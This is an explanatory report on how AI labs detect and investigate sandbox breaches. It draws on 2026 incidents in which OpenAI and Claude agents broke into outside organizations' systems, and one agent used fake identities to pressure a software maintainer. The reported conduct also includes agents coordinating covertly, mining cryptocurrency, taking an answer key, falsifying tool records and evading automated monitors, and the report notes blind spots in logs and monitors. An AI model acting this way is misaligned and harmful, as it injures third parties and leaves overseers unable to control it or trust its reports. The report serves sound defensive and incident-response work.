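# How AI labs check for a breach after a model exceeds its expected limits

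## What has to be established after an unexpected run

AI labs train and test their models in runs, which are sessions in which a model works on a task. In many runs the model works as an agent, using tools to type commands, open web pages, install software and read the results. Labs keep agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent's code can reach. The limits differ from run to run. One design allows no internet access, another allows only software downloads, and a cybersecurity test usually includes a practice target that the agent may attack. A run exceeds its expected limits when the agent reaches a network, account, machine or other agent that the design excluded. A surprisingly high score can be the first sign of such a breach, since a model that has found the answer key will score well, but the score is not itself a breach.

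Much of the public evidence comes from two cases in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of their sandbox and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an unreleased model trained for persistence (the internal research model) and a smaller part to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

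The news prompted Anthropic to search its own archive. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, so the models reached those systems without breaking through any containment, although the prompt had told them they had no connection.

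Different as the two cases are, investigators face the same questions in both:

- Did anything get out? Engineers call traffic that leaves an environment egress, and investigators want to know where it went, what it carried and what it did on arrival.
- What did the run alter inside? An agent may have changed machines, accounts, stored files, model weights or its own score.
- Can the lab believe its records of the run?
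- Why did it happen?
- Is it safe to resume?

Containment means that a run reaches and affects only what its designers allowed, so a model that gets out has broken it. Unauthorized changes break integrity, which means that machines, records, weights and scores change only when someone with permission changes them. Containment can fail even when no model gets out. For example, OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but two months before the Hugging Face break-in some of them were already leaving notes for one another on an internal server.

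Most of the answers depend on the records. OpenAI, for example, reports that its agents planted a tampered software image on an internal server and that it found no evidence of any other workload running the image. The strength of that finding depends on whether a log would have recorded such a run.

### The layers of a run and what each one records

A language model on its own only produces text. A program around it, called the harness or scaffolding, finds the commands in that text, passes them to tools and returns the output to the model. The commands run inside a container, which has its own files and processes but typically shares the core of the operating system with the host, the machine it runs on. The host is often a virtual machine on a larger server. Containers on many hosts use shared services, such as a server that supplies software packages. A network boundary of gateways and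 firewalls surrounds all of this and controls which connections may pass.

OpenAI's research environment followed this pattern. Each run had its own container with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer, and engineers controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Packages came from an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial package server, so that containers did not have to contact public registries. Some workloads could also read web pages through a cache. The weakness was that agents without a direct internet connection could still reach a machine that had one. OpenAI describes Artifactory as the agents' main way out.

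Each layer leaves a different trace.

| Layer | Record | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The prompt and the model's written reasoning | What the commands really did |
| Tool interface | Each tool call and its output | Anything a command set going in the background |
| Container | Processes started, files changed | Everything, if nobody exports the data before the container closes |
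| Host | Activity across its containers, changes of privilege | What happened on other machines |
| Shared services | Requests, stored files, new accounts | Which run sent a request, if runs share a login |
| Network boundary | Time, source, destination and volume of connections, including refused ones | The content of encrypted traffic, and the run behind traffic that a shared service relayed |

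The transcript is the stored record of a run, made up of the model's text and tool calls. Telemetry is the network, identity and host logs that the infrastructure records independently of the transcript. Investigators need both. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a breach in July 2026, and its *Incident Report* shows how the two kinds of record complement each other. Security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff then reviewed the agent's activity and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, which they could not have learned from the traffic alone.

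Telemetry has gaps too. Many of OpenAI's workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, so the account name alone was not enough to identify the run behind a request.

To illustrate how the records are compared, suppose an agent has an hour to find a flaw in a practice program. It may install packages through an internal package server but may not connect to anything else.

At 14:02 the transcript shows a command to install a package, followed by a success message. The boundary log shows the package server fetching three megabytes from the public registry in the same minute, so the records agree and an investigator moves on.

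At 14:20 the transcript shows the agent listing the files in a folder, which needs no network, but the boundary log shows the package server fetching 40 megabytes from a code-hosting site. A script that the agent started earlier may still be running, or another agent may have sent the request, since the server handles hundreds of runs. The clocks on the two systems may also differ, or the agent may have run something other than the command recorded in the transcript. The package server's own request log could rule out another agent if each run has its own login. The container's process list could reveal a background script if someone saved the list.

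At 14:41 the mismatch is reversed. The transcript shows a successful download from an outside website, but the boundary log has no such connection. The page may have come from a cache, or the agent may have run a script that only printed a success message. More worryingly, the traffic may have taken a path that nobody logs, and an investigator could not tell that apart from the harmless explanations using the transcript alone.

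The agreement at 14:02 shows that a transfer of about the right size took place at the right time, but it shows little about what was in the transfer. OpenAI's agents passed messages in the names of folders they created on the package server. That would look much like ordinary use of the server in a log of connections and data volumes.

### The ordinary response to a break-in

Computer security teams had a routine for handling intrusions long before AI agents. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) set out the current version for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, known as SP 800-61 Revision 3. Its 2012 predecessor presented incident response as a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review that informed the next round of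 preparation. That suited a time when incidents were rare and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so organizations need to apply what they learn before it ends.

The 2025 guidance uses six functions instead. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the ongoing work of setting policy, understanding risks and maintaining safeguards. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident response itself. Lessons from any function can change any of the others at any time.

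Detection starts from events, NIST's word for any observable occurrence on a computing system, such as a login. Analysts filter them, study the suspicious ones and declare an incident when the facts meet criteria that the organization set in advance. Incidents include violations of security or acceptable-use policy, so a run that exceeds its limits can qualify before anyone has shown harm. But someone must have stated those limits, which has not always happened in AI evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges that its prompt did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden piece of data it had to capture.

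During the response, investigators work out the sequence of events and its root cause, and they preserve the evidence, protecting its integrity and recording where it came from. They also estimate the incident's magnitude, which Nelson and colleagues count among the hardest parts of the job. Under the guidance, responders look for indicators of compromise (traces of a known intrusion, such as an address, account name or file) on other potential targets as well as the machines they already know about, because a superficial search can miss an incident that is still running elsewhere. Meanwhile, responders stop the spread, which NIST calls containment, though in AI work the word usually means a property that a sandbox should have. They then remove whatever the intruder left behind.

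During recovery, responders inspect backups before restoring from them, inspect the restored machines before putting them back into use, and declare recovery complete only when it meets set criteria.

Throughout the response, responders have to balance acting quickly against learning more. Watching an intruder can yield more evidence than cutting it off, but the delay gives the intruder time to reach more systems. Nelson and colleagues ask responders to weigh this case by case, and to talk to the legal department before deliberately letting an intruder continue.

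### What differs when the intruder is a model

The routine carries over to AI agents fairly well, and investigators have the large advantage of being able to read the intruder's reasoning, because current models write out a chain of thought before they act or answer and the transcript keeps it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argued for using this material in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a year before the 2026 cases. Public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and usually leave out the chain of thought, which makes it hard to see how, for example, a hostile instruction hidden in a web page changed an agent's behavior. The researchers want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and to give investigators access on request. Investigators could then test for three kinds of cause: system factors such as training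 data, contextual factors such as an unclear task or excessive access to tools, and cognitive errors such as a misread instruction.

A model's written reasoning does not answer every question about a run. AISI was able to review its agents' runs in full but still could not say when the main agent understood that it was acting on real people; its analysis so far gives "a mixed picture". Ezell and colleagues also cite some evidence that penalizing a model in training for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behavior.

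A breach is harder to investigate when many agents are involved. OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated on behalf of METR, an independent evaluation organization, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. In a case like this, no single transcript contains the whole breach. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others, so the transcript of an agent that later used one might not show where it came from. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

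Investigators also have to establish the conditions of the test. Labs want to know the most a model can do, so they run capability tests without the classifiers that block dangerous activity in public products. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched theirs off in the runs at issue. Doing so also removes a source of warnings. OpenAI later applied its production review system to runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Evidence is also harder to interpret in a cybersecurity test, because the model has been told to attack. A guessed password would suggest an intruder on an office network, but in a test it may be what the task called for, so investigators have to find out whether the password belonged to a target in the test or to someone else.

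An agent may also be able to alter the records of its own conduct. Human intruders delete logs too, but an agent's transcript consists of its own commands and their outputs. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool records, which show a command or output other than the real one, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

### Three kinds of boundary failure

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, an overview from a trade publication for legal and security professionals, correctly argues that the primary accounts do not support calling all of the 2026 incidents escapes. An agent can break a boundary, cross one that somebody left open by mistake, or misuse access that its operators granted on purpose.

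OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in the package server. After a breach like this, the lab has to treat its own machines as possibly compromised, because the agent has defeated at least one control and may have changed anything it could then reach, including logs.

Anthropic's models used an opening that already existed. Meta's case looks similar. ComplexDiscovery reports that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 got online through a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside evaluator that also hosted Anthropic's tests. In such cases the lab's own systems may be untouched, but because the fault is in the setup, every run that used it had the same opening for as long as the mistake lasted. The lab therefore has to check earlier runs too.

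AISI's agents had internet access by design, to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs they took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, including creating fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. No agent left the sandbox. Actions like these are the hardest kind to spot in network logs, because visits to a code-hosting site are permitted whether the agent is fetching a tool or deceiving a stranger. AISI was alerted only because the agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on that site.

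Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. When the testing firm Frontier Security evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, the sandbox blocked most of the web but allowed access to the code-hosting site GitHub for package maintenance. The model downloaded the benchmark's answer key from GitHub. One could call this misuse of granted access or an overly loose boundary, but either way the remedy is a narrower list of permitted sites.

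The categories also fit single steps better than whole incidents. OpenAI's agents built their first message board with credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability, and the breach came later. Anthropic's models reached the internet through an open connection, but then used weak passwords and other basic attacks to get into organizations that had not given them permission.

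## How a breach comes to light

The first alert often doesn't show that a model is responsible. Weixun Wang and colleagues at Alibaba describe such a case in *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper on training an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first assumed it was an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured firewall or an outside intruder. When the violations recurred across several runs with no clear pattern in their timing, the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was calling tools and running code. Without being prompted to, ROME had opened a tunnel from an Alibaba server to an outside address and used processors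 meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

The training records contained the evidence from the start, but the team had no reason to check them until the firewall raised an alarm. No one suspected the model until there had been repeated alarms. At OpenAI, almost eight weeks passed between the first sign and a full response.

### The signals OpenAI received

According to OpenAI, its agents first wrote a file to Artifactory, the internal package server, on April 20. On May 8 an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not reach. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them through server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending a request from the server's own address and with its permissions. On May 12 another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file, and from the next day other agents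 found such notes and added their own.

The forgery first worked on May 26 at 18:24 UTC, giving the agents internet access. Around then, an internal team saw both an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI staff had therefore seen both behaviors behind the July incident, unauthorized communication and unauthorized internet access, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

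On June 26, agents attempting ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory through a flaw in how it renewed login tokens, and created accounts for themselves. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a check of which network services are reachable on which machines. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognized that the agents were using Artifactory to pass messages to each other and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Two days later, the agents were running their own commands on the server.

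Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it went down. An alert followed on July 5, and responders restoring the service found an unauthorized account, unauthorized repositories and plugins that could execute commands. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the vulnerable paths. A rebuilt server was running early on July 6, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

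The leaders in charge of that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect. Agents reached a public website through the rebuilt server at 00:06 on July 8, about a day after the evaluations resumed, and had a new message board by that afternoon. They first extracted files from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11 and first ran their own commands there at 16:07. OpenAI's chronology lists no alert from any of these days.

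Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates that contact to July 16 instead, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

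At 12:03 on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related activity involving Artifactory's roles. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, but they still had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to a break-in on its own systems. Hugging Face's investigation had also found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account.

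In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is a fair description of July 19, but that day's alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that attack played no part in the events that led to the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face attack because its responders followed up on some stolen credentials and the victim recognized the credentials.

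### Where the time went

| Signal | Days before the July 19 alert | Days before agents ran commands at Hugging Face | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff observation, about May 26 | 54 | 46 | No response that OpenAI reports |
| Port-sweep alert, June 27 | 22 | 14 | Responders identified the source and let the run continue |
| Outage alert, July 5 | 14 | 6 | Responders repaired the server, and evaluations resumed in two days |
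| Hugging Face's disclosure, July 16 | 3 | Five days after | OpenAI inquired as a customer |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Failures to act appear more often in the chronology, and they need a different remedy from failures to detect. The clearest failure to detect lasted from July 8 to July 19, when agents were on the internet, and for several days inside another company's systems, without setting off an alert. More or better sensors might have helped then, but they would have made less difference in May and June, when staff already had the relevant facts.

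The alert of June 27 is the hardest to explain as a technical problem, because the responders correctly described what the agents were doing, including the part that mattered most. They seem to have lacked a rule that made such behavior a reason to stop. An agent in a hacking test might run a port sweep, so a responder could reasonably have found the explanation reassuring. OpenAI now plans escalation triggers for attempts to get around a boundary and for unauthorized coordination between runs. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in its blog post of the same day it writes "should have" instead of "could have".

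In July the problem was more one of interpretation. Responders found a compromised server and repaired it as they would any other. This closed the known hole, but the agents then found another, because the evaluations restarted with the same impossible tasks and the agents had already learned to look for a way around them. Someone who knew about the May observation, the June alert and the outage might have asked whether it was safe to restart at all, but as far as the published accounts show, nobody knew about all three.

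Stopping the run on June 27 would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents that carried it out belonged to later runs and used a different flaw. But it would have given OpenAI eleven days to investigate before agents got back online. The delay also left the server exposed while OpenAI was training models. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a highly persistent experimental model on June 11, with access to Artifactory and to the messages that earlier agents had left there. The internal research model that drove the July attack had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. This timing doesn't establish what the model learned from them, but a lab that leaves a breach open during training risks producing a model that is better at breaching.

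Even after the successful alert on July 19, five and a half hours passed before anyone tried to stop the runs, and much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems happened in that time. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored secrets. By 15:59 they had full control of a host machine, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. The alert had arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

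### How Hugging Face caught the intrusion

Detecting the intrusion was harder for Hugging Face than for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had no transcripts and no reason to expect an attack. It still shut the agents out six days before OpenAI's own alert. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in security telemetry. The system flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals, none of which revealed it alone.

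The way the agents worked made that necessary. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's later and more detailed account, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. That is one every 22 seconds on average, though some of them took place on other companies' machines. Most led nowhere, so the route that worked lay among thousands of failures. Defenders had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organization, says that each of the early probes fell below the threshold at which anyone would have escalated it. A human analyst could therefore be right to dismiss each event on its own and still miss the intrusion.

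The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists behavior that can mark an intruder as an AI agent. The signs include many actions in parallel, repeated actions, routes that a person would be unlikely to take, and log entries containing things the model had made up. These signs are useful to a company that doesn't know what is attacking it. They would help a lab less, because nearly all activity in a lab's research environment comes from agents.

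Hugging Face's detection had a flaw of its own, which the July 16 announcement only hints at. Among the repairs it lists is a change to make sure that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". The agents had broken in on a Saturday. (OpenAI's three monitoring alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, also fell on weekends, though OpenAI does not say whether staffing played a part.)

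Two summaries of the company's later account disagree about what went wrong. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) says the AI system connected the signals but rated them too low to page the on-call staff. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says nothing connected the signals during the attack. ZenML's version fits better with the July 16 announcement, and both summaries agree that the severity rating was too low. The failure therefore resembled OpenAI's in June, when the evidence was also available but wasn't escalated. In this case several layers of security had detected something, and the weak point was deciding how much it mattered, whereas Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* concludes that companies cannot see enough of what agents do.

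The mistake also did much less harm than OpenAI's. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on July 13, about 58 hours after the agents first read a file from a Hugging Face server. The security team had already cut off network access by then.

### What each kind of alert can see

Network telemetry detected ROME's mining, the Tor connection at AISI and the port sweep at OpenAI. It is especially useful because it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the model, or on anything the model writes. It works poorly when a permitted service relays the traffic. After May 26, a boundary log at OpenAI would have shown the package server contacting outside sites, as it was meant to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also passed commands and stolen data through public paste sites, request-capture services and public datasets. noze points out that these sites have excellent reputations, so a filter that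 looks for suspicious domains will let them through.

Identity telemetry records logins, new accounts, issued tokens and changes of privilege. It can expose an intruder whose traffic looks normal, as it did on July 19, but it has trouble detecting the misuse of credentials that the system accepts as valid. On June 26, a flaw in Artifactory led it to issue a valid administrator token to an agent. On July 13, agents stole the server's signing key and used it to forge another token, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI reports no identity alert on either day.

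Both kinds of telemetry are only as reliable as the systems that collect them. The 956 secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for sensors belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, which The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also points out. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that the agents used these credentials. An intruder who did might be able to stop the alerts, so it is safer to keep a monitoring system's credentials where the monitored machines cannot reach them. OpenAI is also adding sensors on the hosts to detect privilege changes that would not appear in network or login records.

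A monitor that reads transcripts can detect what an agent is trying to do, which traffic logs don't show. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." The main weakness of such a monitor is that it covers only the runs it is attached to. It can also miss a breach spread across many agents if it reads each transcript separately.

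Researchers can train a small classifier to recognize the pattern in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that accompanies, for example, deception. This method doesn't need the model to write anything down. Anthropic tested it in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Very simple classifiers predicted the misbehavior almost perfectly. Anthropic cautioned that training the flaw in may have made it unusually easy to find, so the result may not carry over to models that develop bad behavior without being deliberately trained to. The classifier also gives only a score, so the responder still has to work out what the model was doing. None of the 2026 breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI came to light this way.

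Tripwires are decoys such as a fake password, server or file. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch one, so any contact is strong evidence of trouble, which is useful when many other signals are weak. Lee argues for using them liberally because agents cannot easily tell a decoy from the real thing. OpenAI's agents searched for exposed credentials and tested the ones they found, so a planted credential in the right place would probably have caught one of them. OpenAI is now adding tripwires, along with automated probes that check whether its controls still work. However, a tripwire detects only an agent that touches it, and an agent that gets through by exploiting a software flaw may never need a stolen password. In a hacking test, an agent could also mistake the decoy for its assigned target.

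An outage is a poor way to detect a breach, although the one on July 4 led to the most thorough inspection of Artifactory before July 19. It happened eight days after the agents had taken administrator control, and only because their activity overloaded the server. A less active group could have stayed longer. Also, the first task of the people who respond to an outage is to restore service.

Staff can notice behavior that no rule covers, as the team at OpenAI did in May. The Next Web reports that the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research found the agents worked harder to evade automated checks than to avoid humans, which gave staff an advantage that might not last. But no staff could read the output of tens of thousands of agents, and noticing something is of little use unless the person who notices it knows where to report it and the recipient has the authority to act.

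Victims can see the effects on their own machines without relying on the lab's records or candor, but it is much harder for them to see where an attack came from. The agents reached Hugging Face through another company's cloud service and various public sites, and on July 16 Hugging Face could not say which model was behind the attack. It took four more days and a comparison of stolen credentials to connect the two investigations. A lab also can't count on every victim to notice. By July 28 OpenAI had found that its agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident, and it was notifying the services' owners.

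### Would today's monitors have caught it sooner?

OpenAI claims that if the chain-of-thought monitoring it had deployed by late August had been running in July, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The timing is plausible. Agents were back on the internet just over three days before they first extracted files from Hugging Face, so a monitor could have taken two days to react and the claim would still hold. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message on July 8. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each agent's transcript, and those chances were independent, it would miss all 50 with a probability of 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%, and raise at least one alert with a probability of about 92%. Real misses are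 not independent, since a monitor that fails to recognize one coded message will probably fail to recognize the next. Still, even a mediocre monitor has a good chance of catching a breach in which many agents exchange messages.

However, the claim is about monitors that were not running on the evaluations in the incident. OpenAI had been monitoring many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but a better monitor would not have closed this gap in coverage. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation runs in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It does not say whether monitors covered the training runs of May and June, in which the message board first appeared. If they did, they could have raised an alert earlier, but OpenAI mentions none.

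Hindsight is the larger problem. When OpenAI reviewed its old runs, it improved its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it finds) for the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. It then reported that its monitors were very effective at flagging activity related to that incident. OpenAI does not say how much of this tuning went into the deployed monitor. To the extent that the deployed monitor includes it, the result shows that the monitor can recognize a breach its designers had already studied, which is useful but is weaker evidence that it would catch a new one. A more informative test would run the monitor as it stood on July 7 over the July transcripts, or run the current one over a breach that was not used to tune it.

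OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, so it is hard to know how seriously a responder would have taken a page. If an experiment launched 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the security team would receive 20 false pages along with the real ones, which is manageable. At one in a hundred, they would receive 200, and might well start to assume that the next page was also false. Checking OpenAI's claims was outside the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, so the public evidence for its claim about the monitor is OpenAI's own retrospective testing.

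An earlier alert would have helped only if it had led someone to stop the runs. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, an alert reached the on-call staff, and they let the evaluation continue. That lead was much longer than the one OpenAI now claims. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the June alert might have been enough if someone had classed it as severe.

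## Searching old transcripts for breaches nobody noticed

From January 2026 on, Claude models spent hours at a time attacking real companies without setting off an alarm. Anthropic found these breaches only because it searched for them after OpenAI announced its own breach on July 21. A search like this, through the stored transcripts of runs that seemed normal at the time, is called a retrospective review. It can find breaches that happened where no monitor was running, but it can also miss breaches at every step, so how far a reader can trust a finding of no breaches depends on how the lab searched.

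### The steps of a review

A large lab has far more transcripts than people can read, so investigators discard most of the remaining transcripts at each step of a review. They first choose which runs to include. For its July search, Anthropic selected 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

Next, a filter searches for text that shouldn't appear in a sealed test. Some ranges of network addresses are reserved for private networks, so an address outside them suggests that the agent reached something on the internet or tried to. A simple program can check millions of transcripts for such addresses. Filtering for signs of hacking would work much less well, because a hacking test is full of them. Anthropic later ran the classifiers that block hacking in its public products on three of the incident transcripts. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns,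 including many from before the model had reached the internet.

A language model then reads what the filter flagged. Many public addresses are harmless because they appear in software documentation or on the made-up websites of fictional companies. Distinguishing these from a live connection requires some understanding of what happened in the run.

People have to confirm what the model reports by checking who owns the targeted system and whether the agent really got in. In one of Anthropic's cases, the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company, so a reader going by the name alone could have mistaken the attack for the assigned exercise.

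Once investigators are sure a breach occurred, the lab has to tell the owners of the affected systems. Anthropic began its review on Thursday, July 23. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On Monday, July 27, it notified Irregular, which had built the tests, and sent word to the three affected organizations. The two it reached before publishing had not noticed anything.

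Speed matters because the victims' logs may be the only independent record of what the agent did, and companies don't keep logs forever. ComplexDiscovery asks whether an organization that learns of such a breach late would still have the records to reconstruct it. This concern applies to a fourth organization, which a Claude model attacked in January and Anthropic could not have warned before August.

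### Four incidents in seven runs

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In July, Anthropic rated the case of Claude Opus 4.7 as having the most serious impact. In four runs of one test, the model failed to find what it needed on its fictional target, came across the real company with the similar name, and broke into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognized that the company was real and continued. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model also deleted a user's account.

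Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for less than an hour, during which 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. One company's scanner leaked its login details, and Claude used them to get into the company's live database.

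An unreleased Anthropic research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut down the practice machine after 24 hours. The model searched the internet for the machine, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. It stopped after identifying the company as real.

The January case involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a copy saved before training was complete. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's setup kept the command from working, and seven later attempts failed too. Between attempts, it found an outside organization's machine, used a password stored there to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. It stopped when it used up its token budget,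 the amount of text it could process.

Anthropic has since revised its explanation of why the models behaved this way and corrected a few facts. In the first version of its September account, it said the research model had entered several neighboring systems. The next day or soon after, it corrected this to one system, with failed attempts on others. Investigators had been working on that transcript since July, so human reviewers can also make mistakes.

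### Why the July search missed the fourth incident

In July, Anthropic used AI agents to look for relevant material in the transcripts, which it calls an agentic search. It chose this approach because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. They scanned it and found the January breach.

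The July search therefore failed because it left out the January run, and a more perceptive reader of the selected transcripts would have made no difference. A complete list of runs would have helped, taken from a source other than the transcripts, such as the system that launches evaluations or the bills for computing time. The January model got out of Irregular's environment by the same route as the research model, so with a list of every run that had used the environment, Anthropic could have checked all the runs with access to the known hole.

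The search covered 141,006 runs in two days, which is a lot of material, but readers could not tell from that count that some runs had been left out. The omission also affected the dates. Anthropic's July account put the earliest incidents in April, but at least one way out had already been open in January.

### What the wider search can rule out

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched much more widely. It gathered roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of subagents (agents started by another agent). The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and, in Anthropic's words, "no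 other cases of similar or worse severity".

The first stage passed 1.9% of the transcripts, but the seven runs behind the incidents still made up only about one in 1.3 million of those. If the second stage had wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, people would have had to review 9,200 false cases, or 920 at a rate of one in ten thousand. This creates strong pressure to make the second stage strict, but a stricter second stage misses more real cases. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts Claude passed on to people.

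The search found all four known incidents, but four is too few to show that its recall is high. If a search has a recall of *r* and the cases are independent, its chance of finding all four is *r*⁴, which is 5% when *r* is about 47%. The result therefore rules out only a recall below about 47%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A search with 47% recall would on average miss slightly more incidents than it found. Counting the seven runs instead of the four incidents would raise the bound to 65%, but four of those runs were repeats of one test against one company, and a search that found one of them would probably find the others.

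Even 47% is generous, because the calculation assumes that the four cases were a fair test of the search. Anthropic already knew about all four, and they prompted the wider search and presumably shaped what it looked for. Finding them again shows that the search can detect those breaches, but not how well it detects others.

On the other hand, the true recall for incidents like these could be far higher than 47%, but four cases are too few to show it. Each incident lasted hours and left many suspicious actions in the transcript, any of which might have caught the reader's attention.

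A lab could measure recall better by planting test cases. If staff hid 59 varied, realistic breach transcripts in the archive and the search found all of them, the lower bound on recall would rise to 95%, at 95% confidence. With 29 cases, it would be 90%. Anthropic has some material for such cases because it later re-created the incidents in simulation. The test set would also need breaches unlike the known ones, and ideally the people who built the search would not have seen any of the cases.

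Reading a random sample of the transcripts the filter rejected works badly for events this rare. If staff read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million rejected transcripts and found no breaches, they could be 95% confident that breaches made up less than about 0.1% of the rejects. There could still be up to about 472,000 breaches.

Each step also lowers recall. If the choice of runs, the filter, the model's reading and the human check each kept 90% of the real cases, the whole review would find about 66%. The wider search mainly improved the choice of runs, which had failed in July, by including far more of them.

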